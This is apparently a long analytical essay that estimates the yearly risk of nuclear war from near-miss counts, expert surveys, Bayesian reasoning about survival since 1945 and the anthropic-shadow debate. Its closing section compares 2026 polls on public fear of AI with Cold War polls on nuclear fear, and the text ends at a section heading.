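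The lower limit is the weak part of this argument. The range reached earlier for October 1962 was a 2 to 13 percent chance of general nuclear war. If every crisis carried a 13 percent chance, the chance of at least one war in 15 crises would be 88 percent, consistent with Hellman's expectation, but at 2 percent it would be only 26 percent. The upper limit is also high, since a risk of 3.6 percent a year would have left only about a 5 percent chance of 81 years without such a war. One crisis in 66 years, with a 2 percent chance of war, gives a risk of 0.03 percent a year. With limits of 0.03 and 3.6 percent, Hellman's method gives a middle estimate of 0.3 percent a year.

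### Sixteen close calls

A calculation that circulated among forecasters in 2022 applied Laplace's rule twice to a longer list of near misses, 16 since 1953. None led to a nuclear detonation, so the rule gives a 1/18, or 5.6 percent, chance that the next one would. Sixteen near misses in 69 years gives a (16 + 1)/(69 + 2), or 24 percent, chance of one in any year. Multiplying the two gives a 1.3 percent chance of a detonation each year. The published answer was 1.4 percent because its writer had put the first figure at 5.8 percent.

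This estimate agrees with the 1.2 percent from quiet years but adds little support for it, because the two calculations are nearly the same. A longer list of close calls raises the yearly chance of a close call and lowers the chance that each one ends in disaster by almost the same factor, so the product barely changes.

| Close calls on the list | Chance of one in a year | Chance that it leads to a detonation | Yearly risk |
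| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8% | 14% | 1.2% |
| 16 | 24% | 5.6% | 1.3% |
| 60 | 86% | 1.6% | 1.4% |

Filling the list with trivial computer faults, or cutting it to the Cuban Missile Crisis and a few other incidents, would barely change the answer. The person who made the calculation also doubted it, because warning systems have improved and their operators now know many of the harmless things that can set them off, so the chance of disaster per alarm has probably fallen. A figure ten times lower did not seem unreasonable to them.

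The grades reached earlier add information that a bare count lacks. October 1962 contributes 2 to 13 percent. Petrov's alarm and Able Archer together contribute between almost nothing and about 3 percent, and the American and Norwegian alarms add very little. The total is about 2 to 16 percent over 81 years, or 0.03 to 0.2 percent a year for general nuclear war. The true total is probably higher, because this one leaves out secret incidents and several ungraded crises, such as Berlin in 1961. Most of the total comes from October 1962, so an error in that grade would change the yearly figure almost in proportion.

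A more formal study of false alarms and accidents produced a higher estimate. In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler estimated the yearly chance of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9 percent. Their 90 percent range ran from 0.02 to 7 percent, a factor of 350. The estimate excludes deliberate attacks.

Baum and Barrett's later, broader model with Robert de Neufville sorts the ways a nuclear war could start into 14 scenarios on two main branches. On one branch a state means to strike first, and on the other it attacks because it wrongly believes it is retaliating, perhaps after a computer fault, a military exercise or a terrorist explosion. The model comes with a list of 60 historical incidents, each matched to the scenario it might have set off. Listing the scenarios together guards against the omission in Hellman's chain, because an analyst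 who fills in one can see that the other 13 are still empty.

Baum and colleagues nevertheless declined to give a total. They expected any number to involve a lot of guesswork and probably be badly wrong, since historians disagree about how close the incidents came to war. Their caution is reasonable, but governments cannot avoid the question. A government that keeps its missiles ready for quick launch accepts a higher chance of accident in exchange for stronger deterrence, so it has made some judgment about the risks of accident and attack, whether or not anyone has written it down.

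### Asking experts and superforecasters

A third method is to ask people who have thought about the subject. The largest such survey, by Williams and colleagues, was a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. In spring 2024 they asked respondents to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, about 21 years later. The respondents were 110 specialists in nuclear policy, 41 superforecasters (people chosen for their measured accuracy on short-range questions) and 401 members of the public.

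| Group | Median answer | Middle half of the answers | Median as a yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.50% |

The typical specialist spent about seven and a half hours on this survey and a second one about policies, and the typical superforecaster spent about 13. Participants who gave low estimates cited deterrence and the long record without nuclear use, and some thought that 10 million deaths would require attacks on several major cities. Those who gave high estimates cited the war in Ukraine, new weapons and the collapse of arms-control treaties.

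Either group could be wrong. People who think nuclear war is a serious danger are more likely to make a career of studying it, and most of the 514 specialists the researchers emailed did not take part. The superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions about the next one to six months, and nobody has shown that their skill extends to rare events 20 years away.

The specialists' answers are also not very consistent with one another. Their median estimates of the chance of a nuclear detonation before 2030 were 1 percent for a deliberate one and 1.3 percent for an inadvertent one. At that rate, the chance of either by 2045 is about 8 percent. They said that such a detonation would make a catastrophe three or four times as likely, raising their 5 percent estimate to between 15 and 20 percent. Multiplying that by the 8 percent chance of a detonation gives only about 1.4 percent,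 much nearer to the superforecasters' answer than to their own. Medians from separate questions need not be consistent, and some specialists may expect the danger to grow after 2030. But the comparison suggests that the 5 percent is partly a general impression, and that the specialists would give a lower figure if they broke the question into steps.

Earlier surveys show the effect of the event again. Williams and colleagues and Rethink Priorities between them collect the following yearly rates.

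| Event | Who answered | Chance each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear attack within 10 years | 79 security experts, 2005 | 2.2% |
| Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 0.68% |
| Fatal nuclear attack by a state before 2021 | Superforecasters, 2018 | 0.40% |
| NATO–Russian nuclear exchange within 20 years | 50 security experts, 2015 | 0.24% |
| At least 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | 12 specialists, 2022 | 0.11% |
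| At least 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 0.05% |

The first figure comes from a survey by Senator Richard Lugar, which put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20 percent. No attack occurred in that time, but this is only mild evidence against the forecast.

### Averaging the estimates

Rodriguez combined surveys, forecasts and history into two often-quoted figures, 1.1 percent a year for any nuclear war and 0.38 percent for one between the United States and Russia. She describes both as "deceptively precise". The second matches the simple average of 0.9 percent from Barrett and his colleagues, 0.24 percent from the 2015 survey and 0.01 percent from the superforecasters of 2018. Nearly four fifths of that average comes from the Barrett figure, which has an enormous margin of error. Reducing the superforecasters' figure to zero would barely change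 the average.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root. This gives 0.13 percent, a third of Rodriguez's 0.38 percent. The geometric mean treats an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low as equal errors, which makes sense when estimates differ by large factors. Its weakness is the opposite of the ordinary average's, because one extremely low guess can drag the result down. Scoblic, a nuclear-weapons researcher at the think tank New America, would raise Rodriguez's figure to 0.65 percent because relations between Washington and Moscow have deteriorated.

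The eight forecasters who estimated the danger to London in March 2022 ran into the same difficulty. Their highest and lowest answers differed by a factor of about ten million. They dropped those two and combined the other six into a chance of death of 24 in a million over the following month. Combining all eight gave about 3 in a million. Leaving out two people therefore raised the estimate eightfold, and a reader who saw only the final figure would not have known how little the group agreed.

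### What the Carnegie workshops found

The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 workshops help explain such spreads. Experts there estimated how likely a crisis was to escalate from one stage to the next. The stages after the opening crisis were 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by America's adversary, the adversary's use of nuclear weapons in the region, the United States' use of nuclear weapons, and finally a nuclear attack on an American state. Participants could also add paths that skipped stages.

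Participants' estimates of the probability that one crisis with China would end in all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once every second, the wait for such a war would be about 11 seconds by one participant's figures and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Much of this spread comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10 percent chance gets one in 100,000 overall, while someone who gives each step a 1 percent chance gets one in 10 billion. A tenfold difference at each step, which is an ordinary disagreement between experts, becomes a 100,000-fold difference in the result. Participants who gave the very smallest estimates probably just thought the outcome too unlikely to consider.

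But the participants also disagreed about how a war would happen. On average, they gave the route they thought likeliest a 70 to 75 percent chance of being the one followed if all-out war came, but for any given crisis they named between five and eight different routes as the likeliest. In one North Korean case, one participant was almost certain that the crisis would jump straight to an attack on an American state, while another was certain that it would pass through every stage. Specialists and forecasters did not differ consistently in their estimates, so choosing one kind of expert would not have narrowed the spread.

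None of these figures can be converted to a yearly rate, because each assumes that a crisis has already begun and nobody estimated how often such crises occur. They do show how uncertain one input to that rate is. The Carnegie Endowment recommends giving forecasts of nuclear use to one significant figure at most, alongside the range of individual answers. Some estimates from the autumn of 2022 did not meet that standard. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* mentions one of 16.8 percent and suggests that some commentators may have inflated their figures to pressure policymakers.

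### A range that fits the evidence

For any use of a nuclear weapon in war, a range of about 0.3 to 2 percent a year fits most of the evidence. This range includes the 1.2 percent from quiet years, Rodriguez's 1.1 percent and most of the expert answers. For a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people, 0.05 to 0.5 percent a year is more reasonable. This range includes both medians from the 2045 survey and much of the range from graded near misses. Hellman's 1 percent a year for a full-scale war is above it, mainly because his lower limit assumes that major crises are very likely to escalate to nuclear use.

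Over 50 years, the first range implies a 14 to 64 percent chance of war, and the second a 2.5 to 22 percent chance. These ranges are wide, but they still exclude some common opinions. Someone who considers the danger negligible has to explain why a 2.5 percent chance of 10 million deaths can be ignored. Someone who thinks a war on that scale is more likely than not within 50 years is assuming a yearly risk of at least about 1.4 percent, nearly three times the top of the second yearly range.

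The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely on some of the same facts. Forecasters know there have been no nuclear attacks since 1945, and several gave that as a reason for their low estimates. The graded near misses and Hellman's chain both depend on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. If historians have misjudged that crisis, or if the absence of attacks since 1945 is misleading for some reason, all three methods could be wrong in the same direction.

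### Why the average year is misleading

A yearly rate suggests a danger spread evenly through time, like the risk of a house fire. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban Missile Crisis probably accounted for more than 10 percent of the risk in the 66 years from 1955, though it made up 0.13 percent of that time. If the chance of nuclear war was 0.05 percent in each of 78 of the last 81 years and 5 percent in each of the other three, the average would be 0.23 percent a year, which is nearly five times too high for the quiet years and about 20 times too low for the dangerous ones. The three dangerous years would account for almost four fifths of the total risk.

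Baum and colleagues make the same point with baseball. The Cleveland Indians had won two World Series in 114 years, a rate of 1.8 percent a year, yet bookmakers gave them a one-in-six chance in 2018 because they had a good team. Someone who bet on the long-run average would have ignored the most useful information available.

The specialists in the 2045 survey also expected the danger to be concentrated in futures where China invades Taiwan. Their median estimate of the chance of an invasion by 2030 was 25 percent, and they thought an invasion would make a nuclear catastrophe 2.3 times as likely, raising the chance from 5 percent to about 11.5 percent. A quarter of 11.5 is 2.9, so on these figures more than half of the total 5 percent risk lies in those futures. The invasion might not cause all of that share, since a world in which China invades may be more dangerous in other ways too.

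Hellman still uses a constant rate for the future, because nobody knows when the next major crisis will come. A constant rate is sensible for a decision that covers decades, such as whether to rely on deterrence indefinitely, but unsuitable once a crisis has begun. In March 2022, the forecasters who studied London put the chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO in the following month at 0.067 percent. A constant rate of 0.13 percent a year would have implied about 0.011 percent for that month, roughly a sixth as much.

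## Working out what survival since 1945 shows

Surviving a danger is evidence that it was smaller than feared. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can be used to calculate how much survival should change an estimate of the danger. For example, two views of the Cold War might seem equally likely at first, one that each crisis had a one-in-three chance of causing nuclear war and the other that the chance was one in 100. A crisis had a 67 percent chance of ending peacefully on the first view and a 99 percent chance on the second, so one peaceful ending lowers the probability of the first view from 50 percent to about 40. Ten peaceful endings in a row lower it to about 2 percent, because they had only a 1.7 percent chance of happening on the first view, compared with 90 percent on the second.

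The starting probability still matters. Someone who began 90 percent sure of the dangerous view would give it about a 15 percent chance of being right after ten peaceful crises.

### What ten peaceful endings rule out

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is strong evidence against the idea that war was likely again and again. People who read about near misses one at a time often give each something like a 25 percent chance of leading to war, which can sound reasonable for a story about a frightened officer and a faulty computer. But if all 13 cases in the Chatham House survey had carried that risk, the chance of getting through them without a war would have been only 2.4 percent. This is a reason to suspect that most such estimates are too high.

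The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is much weaker evidence against the view that a few crises were very dangerous and many were mild. The table compares several such mixtures with the view that all ten crises carried a one-in-100 chance of nuclear war. Each mixture is treated as being as likely as that view before the absence of war is taken into account.

| Crises with a one-in-three chance of war (the rest one in 100) | Chance that all ten end peacefully | Probability of the mixture after ten peaceful endings |
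| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61% | 40% |
| 2 | 41% | 31% |
| 3 | 28% | 23% |
| 5 | 13% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 2% |

The first row gives 40 percent, the same figure as after surviving a single crisis. The two views agree about the other nine crises, so those nine peaceful endings do not help to choose between them.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 may have been a crisis of this kind. The evidence reviewed earlier suggested a 2 to 13 percent chance that it would lead to general nuclear war. A peaceful outcome would be only 1.13 times as likely if the chance of war was 2 percent as it would be if the chance was 13 percent, so the fact that peace held is weak evidence for the lower figure.

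### Whether survivors can learn from surviving

Some people think even this modest update is a mistake. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), a blog post, describes their objection to the usual claim that mutually assured destruction (MAD), the ability of each side to destroy the other, kept the peace. They argue that if one of the near misses had led to war, nobody would be here to look back on it, so peace was the only outcome anyone could have observed. The objection appeals to a selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave observers or records behind.

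In *Anthropics made easy?*, Stuart Armstrong describes asking seven people, at or around a conference on effective altruism, whether surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. Five got it wrong, and Armstrong had only recently worked out that the answer is yes. The trouble is that two different probabilities sound alike. Given that people are now discussing the Cold War, they certainly survived it, however dangerous it was. But the question was how likely it is that the Cold War was safe, given that they survived:

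P(safe | survival) = P(safe) × P(survival | safe) / P(survival)

Survival is more likely in a safe Cold War than on average, so the right-hand side is larger than P(safe).

A reader's comment below the post gives an example in which nobody dies. Two groups of six contestants play different games. Three people win the easier game and two win the harder one, and a host interviews only the winners. Winners who do not know which game they played should think it was probably the easier one, because it produced more winners, even though the host would never have interviewed them if they had lost.

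### The anthropic shadow

The best-known mathematical version of the objection comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*. They were writing mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and the eruptions of supervolcanoes. Let P be the chance that a disaster strikes in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Given that people exist today, the chance that the disaster is in their past is

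PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

In their example, P is one half and Q is one tenth. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. Five hundred have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and people survive on only 50 of them. That leaves 550 inhabited planets. Geologists on just 50 of these, or one in 11, can find an eruption in the record. The true chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

As Q falls, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in history as a guide to events that would certainly wipe out humanity. They therefore reject a well-known argument that particle accelerators must be safe because more energetic natural collisions have never destroyed the Earth. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the catastrophes that nobody could find in their own past.

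They list nuclear war among the dangers that might end humanity, but they do not calculate a correction for it, and they say that deep history generally reveals little about man-made hazards. *A Pin and a Balloon* also defends the shadow, and its estimate also concerns natural catastrophes. It estimates that in most plausible cases the shadow shortens how long Earth can be expected to stay habitable by a factor of ten to 100.

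### Thomas's reply

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Thomas (2024) accepts the formula but denies that it shows a bias. Thomas imagines Jack, who belongs to the latest of many generations on Earth. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack knows Q and wants to estimate P from the eruptions in the geological record. Thomas argues that if the record is long enough, Jack can simply use the frequency he finds there.

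The argument begins with Jacob, who flips a possibly biased coin many times to find its chance of heads. His dog sometimes barks when she sees heads, but this time she never does. The chance of her staying silent depends only on the number of heads, which Jacob has already counted, so he learns nothing more about the coin from her silence. An eruption is like heads, and an extinction is like a bark. Once Jack has counted the eruptions, he learns nothing more about how often they happen from the fact that none caused an extinction.

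Jacob's case is obviously different, because a bark would not have prevented him from existing. Thomas therefore adds Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and studies Earth's record. She could have found a dead planet, so she can treat the record as ordinary evidence, as Jacob does. Jack can know everything Jill knows about Earth's history. The only other thing he knows is that he is Jack, and this is no more likely if eruptions are common than if they are rare. He should therefore reach the same estimate as Jill.

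An example with invented numbers helps explain where the factor of 5.5 goes wrong. Life has lasted 22 generations, there have been two eruptions, and life had a one-in-ten chance of surviving each. Jack is deciding whether the chance of an eruption is one in two per generation or one in 11, the frequency he observed.

| Evidence | Chance of eruption that it favours | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
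| Life lasted 22 generations | One in 11 | About 79,000 to 1 |
| There were only two eruptions, given that life lasted | One in two | About 15 to 1 |
| Both together | One in 11 | About 5,200 to 1 |

The second row shows the supposed bias. Survivors tend to have had unusually few eruptions, so finding two suggests a true rate well above one in 11. But if eruptions happened every other generation and nine in ten were fatal, life would have had only about two chances in a million of lasting so long. Survival is therefore evidence for a lower rate, and it is much stronger than the evidence for a higher one. Taking both into account, Jack should draw exactly the conclusion he would draw from a coin that landed heads twice in 22 flips.

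Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues consider only the second kind of evidence. The error is like interpreting a medical test result without asking how common the disease is. His reply also covers events that are always fatal. Jack will find no such events in his past, and after enough generations he should be confident that they are rare, like someone who has seen a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row.

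Selection effects can still mislead in other cases. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their ages are almost no evidence about the diet. If the researcher had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence. A person in 1950 who wrote down two estimates of the danger and waited to see what happened was running the second kind of test, since nobody had chosen that person for having survived the Cold War. Younger people can also use that person's result.

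The reply rests on a principle that philosophers still dispute. Thomas holds that people should normally match their beliefs to known chances, regardless of how many people will exist under each outcome. Some theories instead begin with an imagined observer who does not yet know which person in the world they are, and these theories can give different answers even for an ordinary coin toss. Thomas thinks it would be strange to let such a bizarre starting point decide how to reason about coins, and this seems right.

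### Parallel worlds and coin flips

In a student paper, *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology*, Reed (2022) applies the selection argument to nuclear war. Reed assumes that many parallel worlds exist and that each of four close calls was about as risky as a coin flip. One began in Arkansas in September 1980, when a wrench fell 80 feet onto a Titan II missile. Hours later the fuel exploded and threw a nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate. The other three are the 1961 crash in North Carolina of a bomber carrying two nuclear weapons, the B-59 incident and the Norwegian rocket. If each was a coin flip, the chance of getting through all four was 6.25 percent.

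Reed then compares how many people would live in worlds with and without a nuclear war. If a nuclear war kills 95 percent of the population, worlds that avoid one have 20 times as many people as worlds that don't. Even if 95 percent of worlds had suffered such a war, about half of all people would live in the peaceful 5 percent, so nobody should be surprised to be one of them.

But an unsurprising observation can still be evidence. If only 5 percent of worlds had suffered a war, 99.7 percent of people would be living in peaceful ones. By Reed's method, living in a peaceful world therefore favours the safer view by almost two to one. Under ordinary updating, it would favour that view by 19 to one, so Reed's method weakens the evidence from survival but doesn't remove it.

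Treating these incidents as coin flips is a bigger problem. An accidental explosion in Arkansas would have been a disaster, but it would have started a war only if someone had also mistaken it for a Soviet attack and ordered a response. The Norwegian rocket probably also had much less than a 50% chance of starting a war.

### Most nuclear wars would leave survivors

Even someone who rejects Thomas's reply needs to make only a small correction for most nuclear wars. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking estimated that an exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union would have killed 300 to 500 million people. The world had more than 3 billion people in 1962, so on that estimate more than 80 percent would have survived. Famine could have raised the toll considerably, but some people would still have survived to study the period.

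The formula from *Anthropic Shadow* can show how much this matters. In the table, P is again one half, but Q is now the share of people who survive rather than the chance that humanity survives. This exaggerates the selection effect, because a war that killed half of humanity would still leave billions of people who knew about it.

| Share of people who survive | Factor by which the record would understate the risk |
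| --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 1.0005 |
| 85% | 1.09 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 10.5 |

A correction of 9 percent is small compared with the uncertainty in the yearly estimates, which span a factor of ten. The use of a single tactical weapon needs no correction, because almost everyone in the world would survive it. The absence of any nuclear attack since 1945 is therefore ordinary evidence about the chance of one.

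The absence of small nuclear wars since 1945 is also evidence against a large hidden danger. If crises had often led to nuclear use, some would probably have stopped after a few explosions, and survivors would remember those wars. Anyone who thinks selection is hiding a high risk has to assume that nearly every nuclear war would have escalated until it killed almost everyone.

### Sandberg's argument from the timing of near misses

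Anders Sandberg, one of the three researchers behind *Anthropic Shadow*, has looked for signs of the selection effect in the Cold War. He described the argument in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. A war is more likely to leave nobody alive when arsenals are huge, so histories with many near misses at such times will seldom have observers. If the effect were strong, survivors should find few near misses from the height of the Cold War. Sandberg plotted near misses against the number of warheads and found roughly the opposite.

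He concluded that the effect is mild and that correcting for it would less than double the estimated yearly risk. He also thought that Petrov's false alarm suggests the world is slightly safer than it would otherwise seem, because the last step to war may be harder than the earlier ones. But he called this "a very weak update" and said that mistakes in such arguments are very likely.

His caution is justified, because the selection effect would only slightly reduce the number of near misses that survivors find, even if each one were quite dangerous. If each near miss has a 10 percent chance of ending in a war that kills everyone, survivors will find on average 10 percent fewer than they would without the effect. If the chance is 1 percent, they will find 1 percent fewer. To cut the number in half, every near miss would need a 50 percent chance of causing a war, and every such war would have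 to kill everyone.

The known cases are too few to reveal such differences. In the Chatham House list, four of the 13 cases date from October and November 1962, and the next is from 1973. The other nine are spread evenly, with three in each of the periods 1973–82, 1983–92 and 1993–2002, although arsenals grew until the mid-1980s and then shrank. This fits Sandberg's claim that near misses did not become rarer when the arsenals were largest. But if six cases had been due in the middle period and selection had removed half of them, this strong effect would be hard to tell from an ordinary quiet spell, because chance alone would produce three or fewer about 15 percent of the time.

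The dates also reflect factors unrelated to survival. Computerised warning systems created new kinds of false alarm, and some governments have released far more records than others. Sandberg is probably right that the selection effect is small, but the number of people who would have survived a nuclear war is a better reason to think so.

### Three explanations of the long peace

Survival is therefore real evidence that the risk was not very high. But it does not show what kept the risk down, which affects how reassuring survival should be. Deterrence may have worked, the great powers may never have wanted another world war, or the world may have been lucky. General Lee Butler, a former head of the American nuclear command, credited "some combination of skill, luck, and divine intervention" and suspected that the last contributed most.

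| Explanation | What would make nuclear war more likely | Likely effect of abolishing the weapons | What fits it badly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterrence worked | Doubts about whether a state could still retaliate after an attack | More risk of a large conventional war | Arms races and crises continued |
| No wish for war | A leader who wants something enough to fight a great power for it | Little change | Leaders who did not want war still came close to it in 1962 |
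| Luck | More crises and false alarms, whatever leaders want | Less risk of nuclear catastrophe | More than 80 years without a nuclear attack |

The obvious evidence for deterrence is that war between nuclear-armed states has been extremely rare. But Avey points out that the best-known theory of how nuclear weapons keep the peace also predicted that once neither side could win a nuclear war, states would stop racing for more weapons and competing for allies, and crises would become rare. Four recent books find that the competition carried on, though they still accept that nuclear weapons make a major war less likely. Avey asks why anyone should trust the theory on that point if it was wrong on so many others. Statistical studies that allow for other causes of conflict have found mixed evidence on whether nuclear-armed states fight each other less.

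The weapons also caused some of the crises that deterrence then helped to contain. The missile crisis of 1962 would not have happened without nuclear missiles to send to Cuba. A policy can also succeed and still have been a bad gamble. The host of Clearer Thinking calculated that even a 5 percent chance of 300 million deaths amounts to 15 million deaths on average. The guest agreed, but noted that some people think nuclear weapons prevented another world war, a benefit that would have to be weighed against those expected deaths.

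Mueller's explanation, that the great powers had no wish for war, fits the Warsaw Pact's plans, which all assumed a NATO attack. It would also explain the lasting peace among rich countries that have no nuclear weapons. Avey lists several related possibilities, including changing norms, international institutions and trade. These explanations do not all lead to the same forecast. If leaders avoided war because they remembered the last one, the danger should grow as that memory fades, but if they avoided it because trade made war unprofitable, the danger should grow when countries stop trading with each other. Unwillingness to fight also does little to prevent inadvertent war.

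Luck is harder to define, because some luck is involved whenever a possible disaster does not happen. As an explanation, it means that war was fairly likely and was avoided by chance. If that is right, the danger will last as long as the weapons remain ready to fire, and enough further crises will eventually produce a war.

Deterrence and luck may also have worked together, if the fear of losing control helped to keep leaders from fighting. Avey concedes that this sets a high bar, since leaders must have too little control over their forces to feel safe but enough to stop in time. If deterrence kept the peace in this way, it could do so only as long as the accidents that leaders feared did not happen.

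A calculation shows why the record cannot tell us which of the three explanations is right. Suppose, for illustration, that they start out equally likely, and that the chance of no nuclear war over 81 years was 95 percent if deterrence is right, 97 percent if nobody wanted war and 50 percent if it was luck.

| Explanation | Probability after 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of war in the next 50 years at the same rate |
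| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterrence worked | 39% | 3% |
| No wish for war | 40% | 2% |
| Luck | 21% | 35% |

The peace since 1945 makes luck a less likely explanation for survival, but it hardly helps to distinguish the other two explanations, since peace was likely under both. This matters because they have opposite implications for disarmament. The overall chance of nuclear war in the next 50 years is about 9 percent, and nearly four fifths of that comes from the possibility that survival was luck, even though luck is the least likely of the three explanations. Someone who considered only the most likely explanation would estimate the chance at 2 percent.

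Cases where the explanations predict different outcomes, such as the Kargil crisis of 1999, would help to distinguish between them. India and Pakistan were willing to fight, so a general dislike of war did not restrain them. They kept the fighting limited, as deterrence theory predicts, but American diplomacy helped to end it. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, claimed that his army had moved nuclear warheads without telling him, which, if true, suggests that luck also played a part.

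On the figures above, another ten years without nuclear war would only lower the probability that survival was due to luck from 21 to 19 percent. Records of why a government held back in even one serious crisis could change that probability much more.

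## Setting fear of AI beside fear of nuclear war

Americans now report about as much concern about AI as about nuclear war. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked a random telephone sample, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 73 percent were very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent), while 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. In YouGov's poll of late 2025, 65 percent were concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war.

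The 73 percent figure measures worry, and the words "could potentially" make it easy to agree. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes it to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably right, but we can infer little from it about how large they think the risk is. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 percent can sensibly be very concerned. Many people may also have been thinking about humans misusing AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

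### Other polls from 2026

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports the most quoted poll of the autumn, run by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, which ran the Illinois study in 1962. The poll's main question was about the speed of AI development, not about catastrophe. Sixty-four percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right, and 8 percent too slow. A truck driver in Minnesota told the reporters that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job, so he could easily say "too fast" without ever having thought about extinction.

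Two other polls came closer to measuring perceived probability. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Seventeen percent were "almost certain", and 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. Landymore (2026) reports these answers about likelihood under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although the poll did not measure terror. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

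The gap between 27 percent and two-thirds probably comes mostly from the wording, since a "moderate" chance can be well short of likely. The timing may also have mattered. Shortly before the Politico results came out, a researcher left the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. A poll taken then may be as unusual as Gallup's readings during the Korean War. But the share of Americans who expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in September, so their general opinion of AI had barely changed.

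Few pollsters ask people to estimate the risk as a percentage. In one earlier American survey that did, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15 percent, but the most common answer was about 1 percent. These figures could have come from a large group who thought the danger was slight and a smaller group who thought it was very high, in which case a single average would describe neither group.

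Answers to policy questions depend just as much on wording. In the Politico poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause in development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent chose stopping until developers' systems could be evaluated for safety, while 47 percent chose slowing down. Evidently, some people who accept a pause when it is the main cautious option prefer a milder measure when it is offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

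### AI and nuclear war in the same question

The fairest way to compare the two fears is to ask the same people about both. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Fifty-five percent picked nuclear war and 16 percent picked robots or AI, which came fifth, also behind climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. Someone who thought AI quite dangerous would have left it out if three other dangers seemed worse, so the 16 percent reflects how people ranked AI against other dangers and can't be compared with Quinnipiac's 73 percent.

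The ranking is also more than a year old, and opinion has changed since, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 percent. This difference between the groups suggests that part of the rise reflects political loyalties, much as opinions of Donald Trump may have affected answers about nuclear war.

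People also react more to a danger when it is named. Early in 2026, YouGov found that 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In 2023, about 70 percent had told YouGov they were concerned that nuclear weapons would do so. Nuclear weapons are a technology, so concern about technology in general should be at least as high. Three years separate the polls, but a more likely reason for the gap is that "a technology" brings nothing particular to mind. Naming nuclear war seems to have made a similar difference in the student surveys of 1983.

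### Matching the new questions with the old

Some AI questions have a reasonable Cold War counterpart, and others have none.

| Cold War result | Nearest AI result in 2026 | How well they match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annihilation of mankind probable in their lifetime: 35–36% of high school seniors, 1982 | Jain: extinction from AI likely, 27% of voters | Fairly well, though the groups differ and only the older question had a time limit |
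| Worried or very worried about nuclear war: 58% of Californian students, 1983 | Quinnipiac University Poll: concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 73% | Roughly, since both measure worry about a named danger |
| Cuba the most important problem: 25%, October 1962 | Jain: AI among their top two issues, 6% of voters | Roughly, though two choices make it easier to include AI |
| Nuclear war likely within ten years: 48%, 1982 | Landymore: at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, about two-thirds | Badly, because the AI question had no deadline and set a lower bar |
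| World war within five years: 53%, September 1961 | None | |
| Thought about the bomb or fallout in the past week: 27%, spring 1962 | None | |

The first row is the most useful. It suggests that belief in annihilation by AI among voters in 2026 was between the levels that high school seniors reported for nuclear or biological annihilation in 1976 and 1982. The last two rows show the largest gaps. The AI question had no deadline, so nobody will ever be able to score the answers as forecasts. There was also no question about people's thoughts in the past week, so we can't tell whether they spend any time thinking about the risk.

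### Younger and older adults

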